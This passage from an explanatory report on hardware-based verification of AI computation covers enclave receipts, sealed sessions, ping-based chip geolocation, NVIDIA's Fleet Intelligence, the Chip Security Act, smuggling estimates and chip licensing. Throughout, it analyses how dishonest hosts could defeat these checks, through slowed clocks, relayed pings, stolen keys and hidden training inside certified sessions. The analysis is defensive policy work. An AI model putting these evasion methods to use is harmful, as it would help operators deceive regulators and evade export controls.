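At the enclave's speed, a 300-token answer takes 2 minutes and 43 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds on the GPU. Most of this gap comes from running the model on a CPU, since the enclave ran only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because the host had to rent a larger machine.

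Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio matches their ordinary four-core machine. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The Blackwell benchmarks by Asad and Grunseid suggest it could be far lower, since tuned inference lost less than 4% of its throughput in confidential mode. None of these figures includes the overhead of a fresh attestation for every answer, because Schnabl and colleagues timed only token processing.

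The system also lets a company audit a compressed model and serve the full one. The enclave signs a record that the compressed model was made from the full one, and the audit result is meant to apply approximately to both. In the experiment, the compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full version scored 58.9%, although the two runs also used different context sizes. A regulator worried about one dangerous behaviour should ask for an audit of the version that users get.

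### Known code or a sealed workload

If a receipt passes every check and the program behind it is honest, then

y = P(x, M)

where the verifier knows the program P from its measurement and the model M from its hash. A sealed session supports the weaker statement y = f(x, s), in which both the computation f and the stored data s can stay secret. In return, the seal rules out help from other machines without anyone having to read the program.

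The receipt is therefore better evidence for a customer who wants a particular model, as long as the host lets someone inspect its software. An inference server contains a lot of code, and each update changes the measurements, so a reviewer has to approve every new version before verifiers can accept it. A host that wants to keep its code secret could show it to an auditor who publishes only the approved measurements, but customers would have to trust the auditor.

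A bug in the workload also does more damage in a receipt system than in a sealed session. If the bug lets the host run its own code inside the workload, the host can use the receipt key to sign anything. A sealed session already treats the workload as untrusted, so a bug there matters only if it lets the workload break the embassy or the seal.

Receipts interfere less with the service, though. The server can send the receipt at the end, which avoids the seal's limits on batching and word-by-word display.

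A host could combine the two by running an approved program inside a seal. If the embassy added the program's measurement and the model's hash to its certificate, the customer would know what had run. The seal would make any hidden connection in the program useless during the session. However, the host would give up the secrecy of its code, which Bricman wanted to preserve, and would still need the seal.

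### A cheaper model in place of the advertised one

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a host can save a lot of memory by quietly serving the compressed version. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) observes that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another.

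Audits of commercial services support the concern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Answers from 11 endpoints followed a measurably different distribution. This doesn't prove fraud, since compression, different settings or a software bug could also cause the difference, but customers had no easy way to notice it.

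Unofficial resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 academic papers had used at least one of 17 "shadow" services, which offer indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. When they tested three of the services closely, about 46% of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model.

A receipt with full platform checks would expose most of these substitutions. The compressed file has a different hash from the original, and an approved program would not sign the hash of a model it hadn't loaded. For an open model, the customer can calculate the expected hash from the published files. For a closed model, the provider has to publish the hash. A reseller can give its customers a useful receipt only if the provider issues receipts. Because AIR leaves out the GPU, the customer would also need GPU attestation to be confident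 that the host hadn't interfered with the model there.

A certificate from a sealed session would expose outsourcing, but not a compressed model running on the named chip.

### An answer attributed to the wrong host

The issuer's name in an AIR receipt is plain text that the operator fills in. A reseller could forward a prompt to another company's enclave, then pass on the answer and the genuine receipt as its own. The receipt would correctly identify the model and the code, but the customer would be wrong about who owned the machine.

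Someone who wants to discredit a host could also make up an offensive answer, write the host's name in the issuer field and sign with a new key. Key binding exposes a key generated on a laptop, but not one from the forger's own enclave running the approved program. Each host therefore also needs to publish its keys or machine identities. Nitro's format includes an optional measurement that identifies the particular machine.

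For privacy reasons, AIR prohibits permanent hardware identifiers, such as the GPU's ueid, in its receipts, although a verifier might still learn which processor signed the attestation document. Bricman's certificate identifies the chip, which makes it more useful to a regulator with a register of chips and their owners.

AIR's request hash also helps against a user who tells the model to repeat an offensive sentence, a trick that Bricman's basic certificate cannot expose. A journalist can ask the user for the full prompt and check it against the hash. If the user refuses, the journalist has good reason to doubt the story.

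### An old answer presented as new

A host can save money by answering a common question with last week's reply and receipt. The request hash would match because the question is the same. A nonce chosen by the customer would let them detect the reuse, even if they had never seen the first copy and so could not catch it with a list of used receipt numbers.

However, a new receipt does not guarantee that the output was newly computed. A program that stores its replies could look up last week's answer and sign a new receipt for it with today's nonce. The running time on the receipt might be suspiciously short, but the program supplies that number itself, so it could be false. The customer again depends on someone having read the code to check whether it stores replies and how it labels them.

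The nonce is of little use to an auditor who arrives a month later, because the auditor did not choose it. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding a public log that records when each receipt arrived. The log would prove that a receipt existed by a certain date, but not when the model ran. The host could also keep receipts out of the log, unless the rules required customers to reject answers without a log entry.

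### Text copied without its receipt

People will often copy an answer into an email or a report without its receipt, and nothing in the text refers to the receipt. The host could search its records for a response with the same hash, but this works only if the copy is exact. Removing a comma breaks the match, as does quoting one paragraph of a longer answer. Even an honest copy can fail to match if a web page changes the spacing or a word processor replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones.

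Hosts could make quotations easier to check by hashing each paragraph separately and signing the combined hashes. Someone could then prove that one paragraph came from a longer answer without revealing the rest. A single edited word would still make the check fail, and short paragraphs would be easier to guess from their hashes.

Most AI services issue no receipts, and anyone can delete one, so a missing receipt doesn't show that a person or another model wrote the text. A service that issued a receipt with every answer could reasonably ask for the receipt when a user accused its model of saying something harmful. But a student who wanted to pass off the model's essay as original work would delete the receipt.

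## Proving when and where a computation ran

In the worked example, the embassy's two statements gave times to a hundredth of a second and the location as Portugal. The embassy runs on the host's machine and reaches the outside world only through the host's network, so the host could interfere with both the time and location readings.

### Dating the session

Because the workload is secret, the embassy can date only the sealing, at 14:03:04.00, and the unsealing, at 14:03:04.85, not the computation in between.

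An ordinary virtual machine takes its clock from the hypervisor, which the host controls. If a licence for chip G-5521 expired on Friday, the host could set the clock back on Monday and get a certificate with Friday's date. The host could also slow the clock to a tenth of normal speed, so that an 8.5-second session would appear on the certificate as 0.85 seconds. The workload could then do ten times as much computation as the recorded time would allow.

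Intel's TDX and recent AMD processors can give a confidential virtual machine a tick counter that the hypervisor cannot alter. The counter measures only elapsed time, so the embassy has to get the date and time from outside. Suppose the embassy sends a random number to a time server, and the server signs a reply containing that number and the time 14:03:00.00. The reply arrives 0.2 seconds after the request, as measured by the counter, so the true time on arrival is between 14:03:00.00 and 14:03:00.20. If the host held the reply back for an hour, the counter would show the delay and the embassy could reject the reply.

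Outsiders can also bound the session without trusting any clock on the host's machine. A *randomness beacon* is a public service that publishes an unpredictable number at fixed intervals. Suppose the Lisbon company makes its nonce by hashing the beacon's 14:03:00 number together with a random string of its own. Nobody could have known that nonce earlier, so the embassy must have signed both statements after 14:03:00. When the certificate arrives, the company sends a hash of it to an independent timestamping service, which signs the hash at 14:03:06. Then

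14:03:00 < t₁ < t₂ < 14:03:06

where t₁ and t₂ are the true times of sealing and unsealing. A regulator can check both limits a month later if the company reveals its random string. Six seconds allows about seven times as much computation as 0.85 seconds, so the embassy's counter is still useful. The company also has to request the timestamp promptly, because a day's delay would stretch the window to a day.

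### Turning delay into distance

Delay-based geolocation uses the time a signal takes to travel between a machine and servers at known places. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes one version, ping-based location verification, which times signals between a chip and several reference servers around the world. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a round trip takes r milliseconds, the distance d to the server satisfies

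d ≤ 200 × r/2 = 100r km

so a 6-millisecond round trip puts the machine within 600 km.

In sealed computation, the embassy sends the pings itself. Suppose the machine is in Lisbon and the servers are in Porto, Seville and Madrid. The measured times below are invented, based on cables 40% longer than the straight-line distance and a 1-millisecond delay from equipment along the way.

| Server | Distance from Lisbon | Shortest possible round trip | Measured round trip | Maximum distance |
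|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | 275 km | 2.75 ms | 4.85 ms | 485 km |
| Seville | 315 km | 3.15 ms | 5.41 ms | 541 km |
| Madrid | 500 km | 5.00 ms | 8.00 ms | 800 km |

The machine must be inside all three circles. That rules out Barcelona, about 900 km from Porto, and Casablanca, about 850 km from Porto. It doesn't rule out Madrid, which is 425 km from Porto and 390 km from Seville. The embassy could truthfully certify that the chip was in mainland Spain or Portugal, but not that it was in Portugal.

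Faster replies from the same servers would not prove that the machine is in Portugal, because even with the shortest possible round trips, the Spanish city of Cáceres would be inside every circle. A server in Lisbon would help far more, since a half-millisecond reply would put the machine within 50 km of the city, well inside Portugal. Network congestion can only add delay, so the embassy should repeat each ping and keep the shortest time.

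A verifier who knows the usual routes can estimate the distance more accurately. Subtracting 1 millisecond from the Porto time and dividing by 1.4 gives 2.75 milliseconds, or 275 km, which is correct. But a host with a more direct cable could be farther away than this estimate suggests. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fibre, so a host with a microwave link could be up to 900 km away and still reply in 6 milliseconds. An inspector who suspects the host should use the larger figure.

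As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of the method's location error for GPUs in working data centres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, citing a Tech Times report on work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but doesn't describe any measurements behind the figure. An error of 32 km corresponds to only 0.32 milliseconds of unexplained delay, so the method would need a nearby server and a machine that replies almost immediately. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* expresses doubt that delay could locate a GPU more precisely than its country.

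An error of 32 km would rarely matter for a rule that keeps chips out of China, but it could place a chip on the wrong side of the roughly kilometre-wide strait between Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

### What the measurement locates

A host can delay a reply, but it cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 11,000 km from Lisbon, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 110 milliseconds. Each server's reply time sets a maximum distance to the machine, which defines a circle around that server. Added delay enlarges the circle, so the machine's true position stays inside it. If the verifier instead estimates the machine's position from the delays, the host can shift the estimate by delaying its replies to selected servers.

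Having the embassy send the pings gives the host another way to cheat. The host carries the messages, so it could have a computer in the next rack answer in place of the Porto server after a tenth of a millisecond. To prevent this, each server has to sign its reply together with a fresh random number from the embassy. The embassy also has to time the reply with the protected counter, because a clock running 22 times too slowly would measure a 110-millisecond trip as 5 milliseconds.

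The servers could do the timing instead. A server would send a nonce, wait for the embassy to sign and return it, and measure the interval on its own clock. That interval would include the time the embassy spends signing, so a 1-millisecond signature would add 100 km to the radius, and a 50-millisecond attestation would add 5,000 km.

*Distance bounding*, a technique that cryptographers developed for access cards and similar devices, removes most of that delay. The embassy chooses a long random string a and sends the server a signed hash of it. The server starts its clock and sends a random string b. The embassy immediately returns

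a ⊕ b

where ⊕ is the bit-by-bit comparison used earlier to split keys. This takes almost no time to compute. The embassy then reveals a, and the server checks it against the hash. An accomplice closer to the server cannot reply early without knowing a.

The embassy must generate *a* and compute the reply inside the TEE. If ordinary host software handled the reply, the host could run that software in Lisbon and keep the TEE in Shenzhen. A stolen key defeats the check in a similar way. A laptop in Lisbon could use it to sign the hash and answer every ping, so the check would measure the distance to the laptop instead of the GPU.

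A host with genuine machines in Lisbon and Shenzhen might try to combine the Lisbon machine's location with an answer from the Shenzhen machine. The embassy can prevent this by signing the location and the output's hash with the same key in the same session. Forwarding the pings from Lisbon to Shenzhen would fail because the detour would add at least 110 milliseconds.

Even if no key has been stolen, the pings locate only the processor that runs the embassy. The GPU is normally in the same server, but a host could extend the connection between them over a network. The embassy could check for this by sending the GPU a challenge over their encrypted session. A reply within 20 microseconds would mean the GPU is no more than 2 km away by fibre. A model spread across several servers would need a location check on each one. A host can also transfer a running virtual machine over a network, so the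 embassy should repeat the pings for every session or refuse to move to other hardware.

With these checks, the pings show that the hardware is inside the boundary, and the seal shows that the computation ran on that hardware. Without a seal, a chip in the right place could still return results computed in Shenzhen.

John's *Towards Harder Location Proofs* suggests combining network delays with satellite signals, so that a forger would have to defeat two independent systems. John wants forging the evidence to cost more than the proof is worth. That is a demanding standard for AI chips. According to El Español, US authorities arrested a man in October 2026 on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China. If the same chip signed both the network and satellite readings, however, anyone who stole its key could forge both.

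### NVIDIA's location software

By December 2025, NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a delay-based location feature for its GPUs. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as an optional software update that uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. That month, NVIDIA also announced an optional service that customers could install to monitor fleets of GPUs.

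The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA, an open-source program on each server sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. The program also runs the GPU's attestation check, daily or on request. Operators can view their machines by site. NVIDIA's technical post does not describe a location check based on delay, although the feature had attracted attention for that check.

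CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, reports that the agent collects network delays along with its other readings, and that the system signs the data with the chip's built-in certificate before sending it to NVIDIA. The agent runs on the operator's machine, so if it measures the delays, a dishonest operator may be able to change them before the GPU signs. The signature would identify the chip but would not show that the delays were real. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA hasn't specified exactly how it will verify locations for audits.

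Another limitation is that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It monitors older Hopper GPUs without attesting them, although an H100 can produce an attestation report for other services. PC Gamer describes a $160 million smuggling operation involving H100s and H200s, both Hopper chips.

The original service was also opt-in. Jacobs argues in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that such a tool is unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling, because operators can decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA will also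 continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

The announcement did not extend the requirement to other customers. NVIDIA reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked this figure and that NVIDIA has given no start date, list of chips or total for comparison. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, used the service before its general release. Lambda's published comments are about monitoring the health of its GPUs, so they are not evidence of how well the tool locates the chips.

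Smugglers can also disconnect a GPU from the service. NVIDIA might notice that the chip had stopped reporting, but it couldn't tell from that alone whether someone had moved it, switched it off or cancelled a contract.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method of detecting diversion. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill before the Act could become law.

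Accounts of the bill differ on whether it requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes it as mandating location verification, based on a press release from a House committee that supports it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which is looser. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text is clear on the main requirements:

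- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern.
- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections of the approved site.
- The department must also make a rule within a year that requires reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including evidence of tampering or false locations.

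The quoted passages don't specify how accurate a location must be in kilometres, and they require only techniques that are feasible when the Act takes effect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations (declarations, not signatures from a chip) and ping-based location. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee voted 42 to 0 for the bill, which would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. The department could also waive some requirements to protect US competitiveness. Eastland reports only minimal changes since then and describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

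Rough location checks could be enough for a rule of this kind. A 500 km circle around a server in Singapore does not reach China, so a GPU that passed a sound distance check there could not have been in China at the time. However, the bill would take effect slowly. If Congress enacted it in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger ones and up to two more years to require them. Rehman also argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a host with advance warning could move the evidence.

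The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm it. NVIDIA's November announcement makes "infeasible" hard to defend for approximate location, but "untested" is still fair until someone publishes a trial against operators who try to cheat.

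Chip sellers also worry about the burden on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that the new US controls were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, but that he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. NVIDIA has also questioned the need for tracking, because it considers the known diversion of chips insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026).

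China's objection is about foreign access to its systems. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could act as backdoors, and NVIDIA denies that they could. Even without a backdoor, a service that sends regular reports to NVIDIA gives an American company information about the machines that run it.

Supporters of the bill see chip smuggling as a serious security threat. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee behind the press release, says China's AI capabilities rely heavily on American technology and illicit purchases. According to Infobae, CSET found that ping-based checks would be the cheapest of the bill's options. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument that may appeal to chip makers: if owners can cheaply prove that they still have their chips, governments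 may have less reason to extend export controls to more countries. This argument depends on the checks being hard to fake, and the paper stresses that the hardware would need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states.

Location checks also don't detect remote use. A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia that never leaves its approved building and passes every ping. The US Commerce Department addressed remote access to chips in separate rules in November 2026.

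## Detecting unlicensed compute

Remote rental is only one way to use AI chips outside a licence. A certificate would reveal different things in three situations:

| Situation | Example | What a certificate could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chip | A front company buys G-5521 and ships it to China | Nothing, unless the new operator asks for one |
| Declared chip in an undeclared place | A host registers G-5521 in Portugal, then moves it abroad | The wrong region, if the host still asks for one |
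| Declared chip doing undeclared work | G-5521 stays in Lisbon but trains a model that its licence forbids | Only the sessions that the host chose to certify |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification in a similar way. Inspectors would have to check that declared work is what the operator claims, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Sealed computation can help with the first two checks but does very little for the third.

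### Estimates of smuggling

The US has restricted exports of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to China since 2022. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the computing capacity smuggled through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

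Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated the amount of smuggled compute from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and, most importantly, undetected cases. It assumed that about 25% of diverted compute had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, a 10% detection rate would imply a total of 1 million, while an 80% rate would imply 125,000. No data on chip smuggling can settle the rate, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

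The estimate from the Chinese side multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer. Its median was 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Averaging the two sets of simulations produced a narrower range than either alone. That narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are mostly independent, but several of the same cases appear in both.

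Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls those data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

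The quantities documented in detail are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought. Customs totals suggest larger quantities. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion, although customs offices also classify and value goods differently.

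None of these methods uses a chip's ability to prove its identity with a signature, which could make inspections harder to fool. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers for American inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. A dummy server cannot sign a nonce with a GPU's key. An inspector with a register of sold chips could send a nonce to every GPU on a site and compare the signatures with the register. This check needs neither an embassy nor a seal, but it must also verify the GPUs' location, because missing GPUs could otherwise respond over the network from wherever the smugglers had taken them.

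The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows what a roll call might add. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. US authorities are investigating, and nobody has proved in court that the other 50,000 went to China. A roll call would have identified the missing chips individually, so inspectors could recognise them if they turned up elsewhere.

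An inspector cannot always tell from a chip's model whether it was smuggled. US chipmakers have received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including NVIDIA's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). An H200 in Shanghai could therefore be legal or smuggled, and the inspector would need sales records for individual chips to tell which.

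Published model weights can also contain traces of the hardware. Before training, a GPU fills the model with random numbers, splitting the work among its processing blocks. Hopper chips have 132 blocks and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the same random seed produces a different arrangement of numbers depending on the chip (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*). In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models released by Chinese companies since April matched the Blackwell pattern.

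The match doesn't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether the same chips did the training. A developer who knew about the test could also generate the starting numbers on an older chip. But unlike a certificate, the test works without the operator's cooperation.

### Chips rented to restricted customers

Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. US export rules used to barely cover such leasing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting, because it shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

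Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000.

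The rule can also cover chips already installed. A data centre that starts using them for a restricted customer needs authorisation for the change, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The rule depends mainly on who owns the customer, which Bricman's certificate doesn't record. The embassy could add a key for each customer, and a regulator could then count how many chips had served that key at once. But a restricted company could rent through an intermediary whose key looked unremarkable. The data centre's own customer checks are more useful. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises suppliers that the rule presumes they know about a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide this information. The rule may face a legal challenge because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS had supported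 a bill to extend its authority to remote access.

### What a missing certificate means

A valid certificate is evidence that one output came from a licensed chip. An output without a certificate is hardly evidence of anything while certificates are voluntary. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs come from unlicensed chips, and that hosts with licensed chips certify 5% of theirs. The outputs without certificates then include all 100 unlicensed ones and 855 licensed ones:

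100 / (100 + 855) ≈ 10.5%

The regulator started with a 10% suspicion and now has a 10.5% suspicion. If the law required certificates and licensed hosts complied 99% of the time, only 9 licensed outputs would lack one, and the figure would be

100 / (100 + 9) ≈ 92%

Even then, the requirement works only for outputs that reach someone who checks. A company that uses smuggled chips to train a model, or to write code for its own engineers, doesn't have to show the results to anybody. Honest users would also cause false alarms by copying certified answers without their certificates.

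Several parties with different powers could demand certificates. A customer such as the Lisbon company could refuse to pay for an answer that came without one. But the company would learn nothing about the chips that serve other people, and a customer who wants unlicensed compute has no reason to ask for a certificate.

A bank or government department that rents thousands of GPUs has more leverage. Its contract could require that every chip serving it be on a register and that a large share of the work come with certificates. A cloud company could not satisfy this buyer with one specially prepared chip. The buyer could cancel the contract if the records were inconsistent, but it could not search the company's other buildings.

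Treaty inspectors could make certificates compulsory at every declared site. If an operator refused, the treaty could count the refusal as a sign of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation rules do this. The inspectors would report to the member states, which would have to decide on any penalty. An export regulator can act more directly by refusing licences for the operator's next shipment of chips.

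### Accounting for chip time

An inspector who had all the certificates from a site could compare them with the time its chips had available. In a day, 1,000 declared chips provide

1,000 × 86,400 = 86.4 million chip-seconds

If certificates cover 60 million chip-seconds, the remaining 26.4 million, about 31%, are unexplained. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is enough for about 10²² operations a day. In less than six months, an operator could train the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

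Much of the unexplained time could have innocent causes. Chips sit idle at night, break down, and serve customers who don't ask for certificates. They may also run permitted training, which the certificates don't cover. The inspector could ask the operator for training logs and maintenance records, but would need to check those too.

The 60 million could also be misleading. If the embassy seals 32 requests together on one chip for 0.85 seconds, each user gets a certificate covering the same 0.85 seconds. Adding up the certificates would give 27.2 chip-seconds, although the chip was available for only 0.85 seconds. The inspector has to work out which periods the certificates cover on each chip and count each second only once.

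Undeclared chips never enter the calculation at all. Let D be the number of declared chips and C the number of chip-seconds covered by certificates. Then

unexplained time = 86,400 × D − C

If the operator has 500 more chips in a warehouse, they add 43.2 million chip-seconds a day without changing D or C. The inspector still finds 26.4 million unexplained chip-seconds. If the operator certified every second on the declared chips, the unexplained time would fall to zero while the warehouse kept running. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips in China could provide about 57 billion chip-seconds a day, none of which this calculation would include. Inspectors would have to find those chips through records that the operator doesn't control, such as factory output, sales, customs data and electricity use.

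Measuring chip time reveals another gap in the November rule. A restricted customer could rent 700 H100s around the clock without reaching the threshold of about 750. The customer would use 60.5 million chip-seconds a day, more than all the certified work in the example.

### Hidden work inside a sealed session

A host could also do forbidden work during the certified time. The "hello" session lasted 0.85 seconds, but a 30-billion-parameter model running at 18 milliseconds per pass could read the short prompt and produce one word in roughly 0.05 seconds. The workload could train a different model during the other 0.8 seconds.

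The session would then produce two results:

y = f(x, s) and z = g(s)

Here y is the customer's answer, and z is the forbidden work, which doesn't depend on the prompt x. The embassy signs the hash of y and receives no information about z. Once the embassy has unsealed the workload, the host can send z anywhere. If z is a 60-gigabyte file of updated weights, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in 48 seconds.

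A strong outward seal, which resets the workload's memory, would erase z if the reset also covered the GPU and any storage. An inspector would have to require that seal and accept the delay it adds.

The host could even create certified time on purpose, by having a subsidiary send sealed requests one after another until certificates covered all 86.4 million chip-seconds. The chips would spend a little of that time on the answers and the rest on forbidden training. To catch this, an inspector could compare the length of each session with the length of its answer. The basic certificate contains only a hash of the answer, so the embassy would have to record the length too. The inspector would also need to know the model's size, because a slow answer from a large model looks much like a quick answer followed by hidden work.

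### Chips that need a licence to run

Other proposals would restrict what a chip can do instead of recording what it did. O'Gara and colleagues describe *offline licensing*, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a valid licence. A simple version could work like this:

1. The regulator signs a licence containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an amount of permitted use.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer stored in it, and checks that the identifier is its own.
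3. The chip accepts the licence only if its number is higher than the last one, so that the owner cannot use an old licence twice. It keeps the number in a counter that can only go up.
4. A meter inside the chip subtracts from the allowance as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows down.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence on a memory stick. A missing licence has an effect even if nobody notices it, unlike a missing certificate.

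If each licence allows 30 days of continuous use, smugglers who take a chip the day after its renewal get 29 days of full use. Weekly licences would cut this to six days, but 1,000 chips would then need 52,000 licences a year, and a fault at the licensing office would shut down legitimate data centres sooner. Smugglers could also spread the allowance over a longer period by running the chip part-time. A licence that expires on a fixed date would prevent that, but the chip would then need a clock that keeps running without mains power. O'Gara and colleagues list clocks, meters, counters and a secure power source as possible components.

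Offline licensing is still a proposal. Manufacturers would have to design it into new chips, so it would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved already. It would also limit only the amount of computation a chip can do, so a declared chip with a valid licence could still train a forbidden model.

Many buyers would see the mechanism as a kill switch. One government could withhold licences from another country's data centres in a political dispute, or a thief who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With five licensing authorities, for example, a chip might accept any licence that three of them had signed. No single authority could then block or issue a licence alone. Political abuse would be harder but still possible, since three of the five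 could act together.

Another objection is that restrictions push customers towards Chinese chips. The Standard reports that Huang used this argument when lobbying to sell high-end chips to China. For now, Chinese supply limits how many customers can switch. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. The objection would be stronger if Chinese production grew and a licensing requirement made American chips less attractive in third countries.

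Owners can also take their time attacking a licensing system, because they have the chip in their own building. Without strong protection against tampering, someone could disable the meter and run the chip indefinitely.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

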